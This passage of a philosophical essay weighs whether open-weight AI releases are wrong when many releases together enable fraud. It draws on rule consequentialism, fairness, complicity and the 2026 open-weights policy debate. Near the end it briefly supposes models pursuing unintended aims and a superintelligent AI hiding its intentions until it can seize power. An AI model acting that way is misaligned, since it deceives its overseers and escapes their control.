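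Hooker's test still depends heavily on the figure of 90%. If two of the twenty developers will ignore any rule, a limit of seven public models leaves room for both, just as the limit of eight left room for one, and the total is at least 140. But if three developers ignore the rule and publish last, the total is −800. Hooker and Fletcher reply that arbitrariness matters little if the chosen rules have no implausible implications. That may be true of rules against killing or stealing, which people should follow whatever others do, but it is much less convincing for a limit that fails when one extra company ignores it.

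Averaging also has a defect, which Hooker and Fletcher illustrate with two codes at three rates of acceptance. Code A scores 100 at all three. Code B scores 323 at one and −10 at the other two, for an average of 101. Ridge's test selects B, even if the one rate at which B does well is impossible to reach. Similarly, averaging could select a rule for developers because of what the rule would achieve if all twenty obeyed, even when everyone knows that two won't.

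Hooker's code includes two rules that bear on a developer whose rivals publish. One requires people to prevent disasters, up to a limit of personal sacrifice. If nine models have been released and a tenth would trigger the harm, this rule requires the tenth developer to hold back, however careless the other nine developers were. The other rule discourages free riding by not requiring "self-denying restraint towards others who refuse to do the same for you". A rival that has published therefore has little ground to object when another company does too. But the people whom criminals would defraud have not refused to restrain themselves, so this exception probably does not cover them.

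### What the other developers would do

Smith ultimately rejects all three versions she examines, including her own. One reason is that nobody can calculate the effects of 90% acceptance without knowing what the other 10% would do. In one of her examples, a code scores 160 against its rival's 175 if the people who reject it follow self-interest, but 80 against 70 if they follow the prevailing morality. The gain of 40 in the developers' case likewise depends on the two outsiders publishing one model each. If they publish five each, there are ten models and the total is −800.

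Podgorski adds that it matters who rejects a rule. A rule that the richest tenth of people should give away half their income achieves little if the 10% who reject it are the richest. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, includes partial acceptance among the things a theorist has to assume, along with how people will teach and enforce the rules and how similar the future will be to the present. These difficulties are severe for a code meant for all of humanity but more manageable for twenty companies, whose plans and past releases give some evidence of what each would do.

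Smith's other reason concerns rules that depend on what others do. Suppose three factories stand on a river, which becomes polluted if two or more of them dump their waste. Burning the waste costs more but keeps the river clean. The code tells each owner to burn if exactly one of the others is dumping, and otherwise to dump. If all three dump, each is obeying the code, because both of the others are dumping. If one dumps and two burn, they are also all obeying the code, but the river stays healthy. So there is no definite answer to what would happen if everyone accepted this code.

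A rule that lets developers publish once the harm is unavoidable has the same flaw. The limit of seven avoids this flaw if developers publish one at a time and can see how many have already published.

### Podgorski's distant worlds

Podgorski argues that the four repairs miss the real problem, which is that the theory judges an act by what happens in worlds the person acting can't bring about, not that those worlds are too good.

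His examples use imaginary devices called utility landmines, which do nothing until some exact condition is met. Take the rule "do a jumping jack at noon every day". One device will produce endless good things if everyone follows the rule. Another will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while others don't follow the rule. Some people don't follow it, but it would still be the best rule for everyone to follow, so simple rule consequentialism at least permits the jumping jack that destroys the universe.

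If a theory evaluates rules at a different rate, Podgorski only has to change the rates at which his devices go off. Against Hooker, he sets the good device to go off at 90%. Against Smith's proposal, he leaves it at 100%, so that the rule does best at that rate. Against Ridge, he has it go off at every rate above 80%, so that the rule has a good average despite the disaster at the actual, lower rate. Against Parfit, he attaches rewards to incompatible rules at different rates, so that no rule is best at all of them.

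A less fanciful example is a foundation that promises 5,000 units' worth of medicine if exactly eighteen of the twenty developers hold back. Twelve have already published, so the foundation will never pay. Yet if the harm begins at the tenth release, "never release" now scores 5,040 at 90% compliance, and a developer using Hooker's test would have to count the promised medicine in the rule's favour. Now suppose the foundation will pay if exactly ten hold back. Ten developers have published, and nine of the other ten have firmly decided not to. The last developer can secure the medicine by holding back, but a test applied only at 90% compliance gives this no weight.

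If a rule consequentialist let the consequences in the actual case override everything else, any rule could be improved by adding "except here, where you should do whatever is best", and the view would collapse into act consequentialism. According to Podgorski, Parfit's suggested solution was to consider only normal worlds, without such devices. Podgorski finds this ad hoc because the devices only exaggerate ordinary effects, such as a treaty taking effect once a set number of countries have ratified it.

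### Perl's reply

Perl agrees that patterns of behaviour that never occur shouldn't decide what anyone ought to do, so he judges rules by what actually happens. On his *Patterned View*, a rule gets credit for all the good, and blame for all the harm, that actually results from acts the rule classifies as right. The foundation's unpaid 5,000 units therefore don't count. The rule requiring fair trials gets credit for the trust that real fair trials have created, and the rule allowing sheriffs to frame people does not. The rules must also be general, so no sheriff can make an exception for himself.

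Rumbold (2024), in *Does the Patterned View Avoid the Ideal Worlds Objection?*, argues that it doesn't, because an actual pattern can be as far beyond one person's control as an imaginary one. If developers' restraint did a great deal of good in earlier years, that good counts in favor of a general rule of restraint. The rule could then still bind a developer this year, when all its rivals are publishing and restraint achieves nothing. Perl would need a rule that distinguishes the two situations, and his treatment of the polluted river offers one. Under that rule, dumping is right if an owner reasonably believes that the river will be polluted anyway, but wrong if the others are keeping it clean, even if one more load would make no difference.

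Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, also considers devices that do go off, such as a gremlin that causes a new disaster for each person who rejects the morality of Roman slaveholders. His theory implies that the gremlin could make slavery permissible, which seems absurd. Perl replies that rule consequentialists needn't treat this reaction as evidence. One explanation, adapted from John Stuart Mill, is that our moral convictions reflect what communities have learned from long experience, and no community has experience of gremlins. If so, our convictions about mass releases of AI models may also be weak evidence, since communities have very little experience of such releases.

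On the Patterned View, whether a developer may release a model when it knows others will release anyway depends on what causes the harm. Suppose ten reckless developers publish and trigger the harm, and the other ten then publish because holding back would be pointless. A rule permitting these late releases scores 200 for the good they do, and the harm doesn't count against it, so the late releases are right. But suppose all twenty publish on the same day, each because it correctly expects the others to. The releases that the rule permits now include the ones that caused the harm, so the rule scores −600. A rule forbidding such releases scores 0, so all twenty act wrongly.

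On Podgorski's view, no single developer could have brought about universal restraint, so the good it would have done gives neither the late developers nor the simultaneous ones a reason to hold back. But he allows that someone can have a reason not to join a pattern that people are actually carrying out. In his example, someone has a reason not to drive the getaway car in a robbery, even though it would go ahead without them.

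## Taking part in a harm that one's own act does not change

Each of the fifteen developers may do wrong by taking part when they all publish, as Podgorski's getaway driver may. It is hard to explain why such an act is wrong without relying on the difference it makes or on a rule for everyone.

### Making an exception of oneself

Someone who drops litter on a clean street may hear a neighbour ask, "What if everyone did that?" According to Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, the neighbour is accusing the litterer of unfairness. The street is clean because other people carry their rubbish home, and the litterer enjoys the result without making the effort himself. The neighbour makes this complaint without expecting everyone to start littering. Salomon thinks rule consequentialists turned this one complaint into a test of every act, which exposed them to the ideal world objection.

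Salomon asks whether disaster would follow, or an important public good would disappear, if everyone in the same circumstances acted the same way. If so, a person who acts that way is unfairly making an exception of himself. The unfairness counts against the act, but enough good can outweigh it, so the act isn't necessarily wrong. Even an act consequentialist can accept that unfairness counts against an act, by treating the unfair act itself as a bad part of the outcome.

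Suppose all fifteen developers want the users a release would bring, but fourteen hold back because of the danger. The fifteenth publishes, and its model does no harm. It is still free riding on the others' restraint, which keeps the number of released models low enough to be safe, and it gains users that they gave up. Each of the fourteen could ask why the fifteenth should be the one to publish.

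Salomon, like Pogge, thinks that whether a release is unfair to other developers depends on why they hold back. On this view, a developer does nothing unfair to rivals that keep their models closed because it is more profitable. Wieland would still fault a developer that didn't care what its rivals wanted. Salomon thinks such indifference may show a flaw of character but doesn't make the release unfair.

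Even a clearly unfair act may be permissible. Salomon considers a community whose fishers all use small nets, because large ones would deplete the stock if everyone used them. One fisher could buy a trawler without endangering the stock and use the extra income to help the community. Salomon calls this unfair but leaves open whether the benefit outweighs the unfairness. A lone release that does 20 units of good raises the same question, and Salomon offers no way to weigh the unfairness against the good.

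Appeals to fairness are least useful when the harm occurs. If all fifteen developers publish, nobody is holding back, so nobody is free riding. Salomon accepts that people who drive to work in a place where no one has cut emissions are not free riding either. Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, argues more generally that free riding requires successful cooperation, which is often missing when people cause harm collectively. Fairness therefore gives a reason against a lone release that does no harm, but not against the fifteen releases that together cause the harm. It might still give a reason against the first release, because the other fourteen developers were holding back then.

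### Helping to cause the harm

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that appeals to fairness or group membership can't solve the problem on their own, because they don't answer someone who sincerely asks what good it would do to act differently. Her own answer is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of people voting for Hillary Clinton in that year's US presidential election. Many would think of their vote as a small but real step towards electing her, without believing that it would decide the result.

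Not every cause helps in this sense. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, gives the example of people who bail out a sinking ship with buckets. If they bail fast enough, their work is part of what keeps the ship afloat. But if automatic pumps would otherwise have started just in time, the bailing was superfluous because the ship was never going to sink. An act can help only if the outcome is still "up in the air", meaning it is possible both that enough acts of this kind will bring the outcome about and that it will not occur because there are too few.

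Suppose the fifteen developers publish one at a time and nobody knows how many will do so. Each of the first ten helps to cause the harm, because until the tenth release it might still not happen. The last five do not, because by then the harm is certain and nobody can recall the weights. If all fifteen publish on the same morning without knowing one another's plans, they all help to cause the harm. Nefsky can therefore object to all fifteen releases in this second case, even though no developer could have prevented the harm by holding back.

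Kahn (2023) uses this account to argue for a duty of restraint in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*. The duty applies when serious harm threatens but isn't yet inevitable, even if so many people are contributing that one person's restraint would change nothing. Kahn compares it with a narrower duty, based on a suggestion of Parfit's, that falls only on the smallest group whose restraint would prevent the harm. In her example, three chemicals that are harmless alone react in a lake and produce a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release the first chemical, thirty the second and forty the third. Under the narrower duty, only the twenty act wrongly, and the gas still forms if even one of them ignores the duty. Kahn would require all ninety to stop, which she thinks is fairer and more likely to work.

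Of the fifteen developers, six would have the narrower duty, but it wouldn't determine which six, and a single defector would make the others' sacrifice useless. Kahn's duty would apply to all fifteen, and 180 units of good would be lost if they all obeyed it. Kahn accepts that restraint requires significant sacrifice. She treats it as a stopgap for imminent harms and thinks that people's main long-term duty is to work together for institutions, usually governments, that can prevent the harm while losing less good and share the burden fairly.

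Nefsky describes the obligation as *imperfect*, meaning it requires people to hold back often enough, but not every time. That suits someone who uploads dozens of fine-tuned variants a year, but it fits the developer of a major model less well, because ten releases are enough to cause the harm and each developer may have only one to decide about.

It is also unclear how much weight helping should get. Nefsky criticises expected-value arguments for sometimes producing reasons so weak that a minor convenience would outweigh them. Asker argues that Nefsky's own account can't provide strong enough reasons in all the cases it is meant to cover. A developer needs some idea of this weight to compare helping to cause a harm with 20 units of good.

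Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, finds another gap. In an example of Parfit's, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to ten thousand thirsty people in a desert. Gunnemyr adds someone whose pint contains sand. Pouring it into the cart is useless, yet it counts as the right kind of act if that kind is "pouring one's pint into the cart". Similarly, releasing a toy model that no criminal would want counts as helping to cause the harm if the relevant kind of act is "publishing an open-weight model". To choose a better description, we would already have to know which releases contribute to the harm.

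### Bringing the harm closer

Gunnemyr instead asks whether an act brings an outcome closer to happening. In *Reasons for action*, Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) describe two engineers who notice a problem at a nuclear power plant. Each presses a button that would have been enough on its own to shut the reactor down safely. Neither engineer makes a difference, but each has a reason to press the button because doing so makes the safe shutdown more secure.

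Roughly, an outcome is more secure the more things would have to change to prevent it. When fifteen developers have each released a model, the harm would have been prevented only if six of them had held back. If one had held back, only five more would have had to do the same. That developer's restraint wouldn't have prevented the harm, but it would have made the harm less secure, so each of the fifteen had a reason not to release its model.

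Gunnemyr and Touborg also rely on a principle that act consequentialists can't always satisfy. It holds that if people produce a worse outcome than they could have produced together, at least one of them has failed to do what he or she had reason to do. When both developers publish, for a total of −98, an act consequentialist finds no fault with either. According to the principle, at least one of them ignored a reason to hold back, and since their positions are identical, both did.

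This account needs a way to decide which possibilities are relevant. Gunnemyr discusses a plant that dies because Bob, who had promised to water it, didn't. The Queen of England didn't water it either, but nobody would call her a cause of its death, because there was never a relevant possibility that she would. A developer might similarly argue that if its rivals were always going to publish, a world in which enough of them held back is as remote as one in which the Queen waters the plant, and its own release brought the harm no closer. Whether this argument holds depends on the rivals, for example on whether any of them would have joined an agreement to hold back.

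Gunnemyr holds that a developer that had a reason not to publish is to blame for the harm only if its release was part of what actually led to the harm and it published because it didn't care enough. If no criminal ever used a developer's model, the developer isn't to blame for the frauds that followed, even if it ignored a good reason to hold back.

### Joint wrongdoing

In February 1945, more than a thousand Allied planes took part in the bombing of Dresden. If any one of the eight thousand crew members had refused to take part, the firestorm would have been just as deadly. Gunnemyr reports that the philosopher Christopher Kutz still holds each of them accountable, because each intentionally took part in what they did together. People who take part in this way are *complicit* in the harm, whether or not their own acts made a difference.

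Kutz's principle would apply to a team of volunteers who strip a model of its safeguards so that others can misuse it, even if no single member was needed. The fifteen developers, however, are competitors with no shared plan. For cases like theirs, Kutz uses the example of Americans whose car air conditioning damages the ozone layer. They don't plan anything together either, but Kutz wants them to see themselves as participants in a shared way of life that does the damage.

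Gunnemyr objects that this view picks out the wrong people. It includes drivers who share the way of life but have no air conditioning, and it leaves out a hermit who burns coal every night for fun. Applied to open-weight models, it would include every company in the open-source community, however harmless its models, and might leave out an outsider who published a dangerous one.

The philosopher Brian Lawson has amended Kutz's principle so that a person need only knowingly contribute to a collective harm to be complicit in it. That fits the developers better, but it requires an account of what counts as contributing, which Nefsky and Gunnemyr try to give. Nefsky also warns against saying that people take part through what their acts express. If that were enough, someone with a pint of water could do their part by holding up a supportive banner instead of giving the water away, and a developer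 could avoid complicity by publishing its model with a statement of concern.

### Enabling harm and controlling it

Unlike the Dresden crews, who dropped the bombs themselves, an AI developer enables other people to commit fraud, and many deontologists think that enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it. Budolfson makes a related point about shoppers. People buy meat in much the same way in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, but he says that farm animals are generally treated better in the last two countries. He concludes that producers' conduct and government policies, not shoppers' behaviour, are the main cause of mistreatment in the United States. Similarly, people can download the same weights in almost any country, so if fraud is common in one and rare in another, local criminals, banks and police probably explain the difference.

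Enabling can still matter morally. In one of Gunnemyr's cases, a thirsty person waits at the end of a long gutter, and water will reach them only if you remove an obstacle. You don't supply the water or push it along, but you have a reason to remove the obstacle and would be to blame for leaving it there. Publishing a model also removes an obstacle for both students and fraudsters.

Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, argues against treating a model's release as the only decision that counts. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for running websites. If someone uses Drupal for a fraudulent site, he argues, the site's owner is responsible and the project isn't. The project is responsible for what it controls, such as how it handles security flaws.

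The developer of an open-weight model controls its training, testing and release. Companies that build products with the model decide which data and tools it can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users decide whether to misuse it deliberately. A model can write a command that would damage a database, but the command runs only if the permissions people have set allow it.

This division works well when a responsible company stands between the model and the victim. But a criminal who downloads the weights is both the builder and the user, and won't add an approval step. Buytaert draws a comparison with alcohol. In many US states, a bar can be held liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm. However, a bar can look at each customer, while a developer that publishes weights makes one decision for all its users and never sees most of them.

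Buytaert accepts that release could be the last moment of meaningful control over a model that makes mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier. He would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model posed such a danger and that the block would meaningfully reduce it. If the harm in the central case were of this kind, a government could not meet the second condition for any single developer, because blocking one of the fifteen releases would prevent none of the harm. It could meet the condition only by considering several releases together.

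### How essential the harm is to the act

Budolfson thinks the ordinary notion of complicity is too broad. Almost everything in the shops depends on transport and therefore on oil companies, which he says routinely commit serious abuses. If any such connection made a purchase seriously wrong, almost every purchase would be seriously wrong. He proposes instead that the more *essential* a harm is to an act, the stronger the reason against the act. We measure this by asking how different the world would have to be for the same act to succeed without the harm.

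Suppose violent criminals control the supply of avocados. The harm is serious but not essential to the product, because honest traders could sell the same avocados. Now imagine a skin cream that manufacturers can make only from the bodies of people they have killed. A rival cream involves no killing, but misconduct by its suppliers and by fuel companies causes just as much harm in total. Budolfson thinks it is worse to buy the first cream, even if no single purchase affects anyone.

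His examples concern harm done in making a product, whereas the harm from an open-weight release comes afterwards. If the idea extends to later harm, it counts little against most releases, because students and companies could use the same weights even if there were no fraudsters. It would count heavily against releasing a model fine-tuned to write malicious software and advertised to criminals, because that release would fail in its purpose if nobody used the model to do harm.

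That distinction between two kinds of model is sensible, but it helps little in the central case. If enough other developers held back, the harm could disappear without any change to a given developer's model or its purpose. Budolfson gives less weight to harm that depends on other people's conduct far in the background. On his view, the reason against each of the fifteen releases is therefore weak, although together they cause the harm.

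### Hard limits and broken norms

In 2026, people who worry about AI were debating whether to work with the least irresponsible AI companies or to campaign for a halt. Some on each side suspected the other of breaking a *deontological bar*, a rule that people shouldn't break even for a good result. In *What Deontological Bars?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to say when such a rule applies. He doesn't discuss releasing model weights, but his answer can be extended to it.

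Alexander first rejects Kant's test because it would be disastrous if Ukraine alone abolished its military, an example much like Parfit's about pacifism. He then tries the rule that nobody should be the first to break a norm that generally works. That rule permits too much, because plenty of people online already exaggerate for a good cause and he doesn't think that entitles him to do the same.

Alexander tentatively settles on a rule against doing anything that would be bad if everyone did it, except when the norm has broken down so that following it would mean cooperating while one's enemy defects. The exception lets Ukraine keep its military, but it doesn't let Alexander mislead his readers, because other bloggers' dishonesty isn't aimed at him and doesn't doom him to lose.

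If all fifteen developers published, the result would be bad, so the rule forbids each release unless the exception applies. Alexander worries that people who want to break a norm will always find signs that it has already failed. He doesn't think the recent attempts to assassinate President Trump have ended the norm against assassination. By the same reasoning, one or two releases wouldn't free the other developers from a norm of restraint.

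By one possible standard, the norm still works as long as the remaining developers can prevent the harm by following it. If ten releases are enough to cause the harm, the norm would stop working at the tenth release, or earlier if enough of the other developers were certain to publish. Nefsky and Kahn would stop requiring restraint at the same point.

Alexander's exception depends on how much a person loses by following the norm. He doubts that losing 10% of his subscriptions to less honest bloggers would justify joining them, and he can't say what percentage would. Suppose nine developers have published and the tenth has lost half its users to them. If that loss is large enough, Alexander's exception allows the tenth to publish and trigger the harm. The other standard forbids this because the tenth developer's restraint still protects everyone.

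The other standard seems better when outsiders would suffer the harm. Ukraine's military defends Ukrainians against a country that broke the norm, but releasing a tenth open-weight model does nothing to protect the victims of fraud.

Alexander notices that his rule has another awkward result. Because plenty of other people are already doing the job, it would let someone become a concentration camp guard on the grounds that he would be only 90% as brutal as his colleagues. A developer that publishes its model because it is slightly safer than its rivals' makes a similar argument. Alexander thinks that to turn the job down, one would have to act as if everyone would follow the rule while knowing that they won't, and this brings back the problem of disarmament.

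One critic replied to Alexander that a bar must depend on what the person believes. On this view, working for an AI company is barred, if at all, only for someone who thinks the company is likely to do great harm. The critic argued that if the facts alone decided the matter, the bar would really be consequentialist.

How the bar applies to developers depends on which belief counts. All fifteen correctly believe that their own model is safe on its own. If that belief excuses them, nobody violates the bar and the harm still occurs. A developer that expects nine others to publish, and knows that ten such models are dangerous, has a relevant belief about the releases taken together, so the bar would apply to it. But a developer that never considered its rivals' plans would be excused, which gives companies a reason not to find out what those plans are.

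A commenter pointed out that hard rules exist partly to coordinate people with different beliefs and values. Such rules therefore have to bind even those who think the rule is wrong in their case. A ban that applied only to developers who expected harm would restrain the most worried companies and leave the most confident ones free to release their models.

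## The case that open release is permissible or required

In the story of the fifteen developers, each release did 20 units of good, so the world lost at most 20 units when a developer held back. Supporters of open weights think the real loss is much larger. They argue that open models give people control over their own tools, let outsiders study AI, help defenders keep up with attackers, lower prices and stop a few companies from gaining too much power. One good release can provide some of these benefits, but others require several independent developers. If the benefits are large enough, the harmful pattern is for everybody to hold back.

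### Benefits that one release can provide

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident who needs AI to plan a protest in one night. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her queries, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI, adds that closed models generally require a payment card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. A model running on her own computer avoids these problems, although he admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet do the work activists need.

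One capable model that ran on an ordinary laptop would give a dissident writer most of what she wants from open models, and nobody could take it away. A second model would help mainly if it differed from the first. For example, if the first came from a company subject to the government she opposes, it might avoid the subjects she writes about.

Researchers need a model's weights to modify it or examine its internal workings. One open model in each generation would allow much of this work, and two or three more would let researchers check whether a finding holds generally. But weights alone may be more useful for misuse than for research. Elizabeth Seger, a policy researcher in London, told the Carnegie Council that many of the harms require only the weights, while many of the benefits also require the training code and an account of how the developer built the model.

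A few developers can also supply the base models for many adaptations. Ben Brooks's AI Frontiers essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts over 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

Defenders against cyberattacks may need only one suitable model, as Hugging Face did, though a few alternatives would reduce the danger of monoculture.

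### Benefits that need several developers

A single release can lower prices because many companies can compete to run the same weights, but those companies can't produce next year's model. If the developer stops publishing, its users have to keep an ageing model or go back to a closed one. Brooks describes how Meta, which had championed open models at the frontier, delayed its largest open model in 2025 and suggested that it might put its future "superintelligence" models behind a paywall. This gave anyone who relied on Meta alone reason to worry, but they would have lost little if they had had five open developers to choose from.

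Some evidence suggests that open models compete with closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative prices and capabilities.

Concentrated power is the concern that depends most on the number of developers. Seger thinks the debate is about control and that both sides have a serious problem. Closed release leaves a few companies in charge of a very profitable technology that could affect the well-being of whole populations and widen the gap between countries that control AI and those that don't. Open release may give the same technology to people who want to do damage. The most convincing argument she has heard for corporate control is that a very dangerous model is easier to regulate if only three or four organisations have it, but she isn't sure she accepts that argument.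 In October 2026 she still thought that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Konwinski (2026) worries in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that deciding who may use the most advanced models can lead even a well-meaning company to see itself as the technology's governor, although nobody chose it for that role.

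One open developer would do little to reduce dependence, since a country that built its public services on that developer's models would rely on it for improvements. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) warns of this kind of dependence and of another, in which a country adopts an open model together with a foreign company's cloud service and chips. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. Several open developers would reduce the first kind of dependence but not the second. Widder, Whittaker and West, as summarised by The Living Library, similarly find that openness alone doesn't change the concentration of power in AI.

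A company that publishes twenty comparable models may add twenty to the number that matters for misuse, but it is still only one independent alternative to the closed companies. If a single government could order five companies to stop publishing, those five might also count as one alternative.

### When everybody holds back

Suppose concentrated control of AI does 1,200 units of harm unless at least four independent developers release their models. As before, there are fifteen developers, each release does 20 units of good, and the tenth release triggers 1,000 units of harm through misuse.

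| Developers that publish | Good done by the releases | Harm from concentrated control | Harm from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | −1,200 |
| 3 | 60 | 1,200 | 0 | −1,140 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 9 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 | −800 |
| 15 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 | −700 |

Kant's test now counts against restraint. A developer might act on the maxim "To protect my profits, I will keep my weights private and leave publishing to others." If all fifteen act on it, the total is −1,200, which is worse than if all fifteen publish, so nobody could will that they all do. A closed company that benefits from research on other companies' open models also faces Salomon's charge of free riding.

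But the threshold objection applies here too. If the test makes it wrong for any developer to stay closed, the test also makes it wrong for the tenth developer to withhold its model when nine are already out, even though withholding it prevents the harm from misuse. Hedden's farming example has the same structure.

A maxim that depends on how many models are already out avoids both harms. Developers would publish if fewer than four independent developers had done so, could choose either way for the fifth through ninth releases, and would hold back after that. With three models out, the fourth release is worth 1,220 units, and there is a strong case that it is *required*. The fifth is merely permissible, and the tenth is wrong. When no models are out, no single developer can end the concentration of power, so the first to publish has to rely on three others to follow.

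These conclusions depend on the invented numbers. If concentrated control caused only 500 units of harm, universal restraint would be better than universal release (−500 versus −700), though publishing between four and nine models would still be best. If the third release were enough to trigger the misuse, no number of releases would avoid both harms, and the developers would have to choose the smaller one.

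Even when another release is needed, it may be unfair to demand it of a particular company, because strong models are expensive to develop. Hedlin proposes that the US government share the cost by promising to pay, on delivery, for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He thinks the promise would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars.

Hedlin's main reason for supporting open release is that if American companies held back, users would be left with Chinese models that may be less safe. But releasing a safer model helps only if users switch to it, and criminals have no reason to choose a model with better safeguards.

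### The open letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, two dozen companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers (AI News, 2026). Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft. They include Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face, Mistral and the Linux Foundation, as well as Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

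The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They claim that open models let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training it from scratch or paying the highest prices for every task. They say the resulting competition spreads the gains, and that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure.

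They ask the government to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared data, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend *distillation*, using one model's outputs to help train another. They want specific legal and commercial measures against its unlawful uses, but no sweeping restriction on the technique.

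Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. His second is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems and pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He accepts that open models may make this second set of risks worse, but argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

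Amodei instead proposes that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to some of them because it has its own reasons to fear AI-made biological weapons.

Amodei and the signatories agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Both oppose a ban and want targeted measures against the abuse of distillation. Amodei also accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases".

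Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree about safety. Amodei rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well. The letter's wording is more cautious than the claims he rejects. The signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they never say outright that defenders gain more than attackers.

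The practical disagreement is about what to do while nobody knows who gains more. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which suggests acting after there is evidence of damage. Amodei wants compulsory tests before release but doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander similarly calls Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the company supports open models without dangerous capabilities while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Seger noticed the same gap in early testing proposals, which required developers to look for dangers but didn't settle what they could publish if they found some.

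Tests of single models would also approve all fifteen releases in the central case. The letter has the opposite weakness, because it defends an ecosystem of many open models, which can be good even if some of the releases should not have happened. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes in its own defence of openness that the benefits don't by themselves determine whether a developer should publish a given model.

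Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest has taken over the debate on all sides. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them. These motives are a reason to check the companies' claims about who benefits, but don't show which claims are false.

### Brooks on keeping open models behind the frontier

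Some companies compromise by publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. Brooks points out that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and that OpenAI released GPT-5, a more capable closed model, two days later. He argues against making this gap between open and closed models permanent.

Brooks first argues that a regulator should consider how much confidence risk estimates deserve, as well as how likely and how bad the harm would be. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. Such measures needn't involve the model, since banks can block suspicious payments and laboratories can control the materials for dangerous weapons. In August 2025 he found little evidence that open models had materially increased the risk of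 catastrophe.

Brooks's second argument is that caution also harms people. If open models always lag behind closed ones, every business, worker and public agency that needs the best AI will have to rent it from a few companies, an arrangement he compares to feudalism. These users will not be able to inspect the model properly, adapt it freely or be sure that their data stays private.

Withholding a model may not be the safe choice when the facts are uncertain, because it can leave users dependent on closed companies. How much an open developer at the frontier would add depends on how far behind other open developers are. If they are three months behind, most users who wait will soon have what they wanted, but if they are several years behind, those users will depend on closed companies for most of their important work.

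Brooks's standard of evidence works less well for aggregate harm. In the central case, every study of a single model would correctly find no serious danger, so the evidence he asks for would not exist until the tenth release had caused the harm. A regulator would need to estimate the combined effect of several more releases, which would always be less certain than a test of one model. The facts have also changed since he wrote. In September 2026, according to Newsroom America, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks.

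If necessary, Brooks would require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and record the reasons for their decision. This is close to Amodei's third measure, but Brooks would place the burden of proof on whoever wanted to stop the release.

### Alexander's argument for waiting

Alexander expects that open-weight AI will eventually prove unsustainable, yet he advises people who worry about AI not to campaign against it now. His argument has four main premises:

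1. Governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, even excessively, after a small one.
2. Campaigners have limited influence and should spend it on early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.
3. Misuse of open models will cause small disasters before it causes an enormous one.
4. Once a small disaster has happened, governments will act in time to prevent the enormous one.

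He thinks an attempt by a superintelligent AI to seize power would be different because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. That danger justifies early action. Criminals who use open models for hacking, by contrast, will give plenty of warning. They will do billions of dollars of damage, and then the government will ban open weights unless defenders can cope by using AI themselves.

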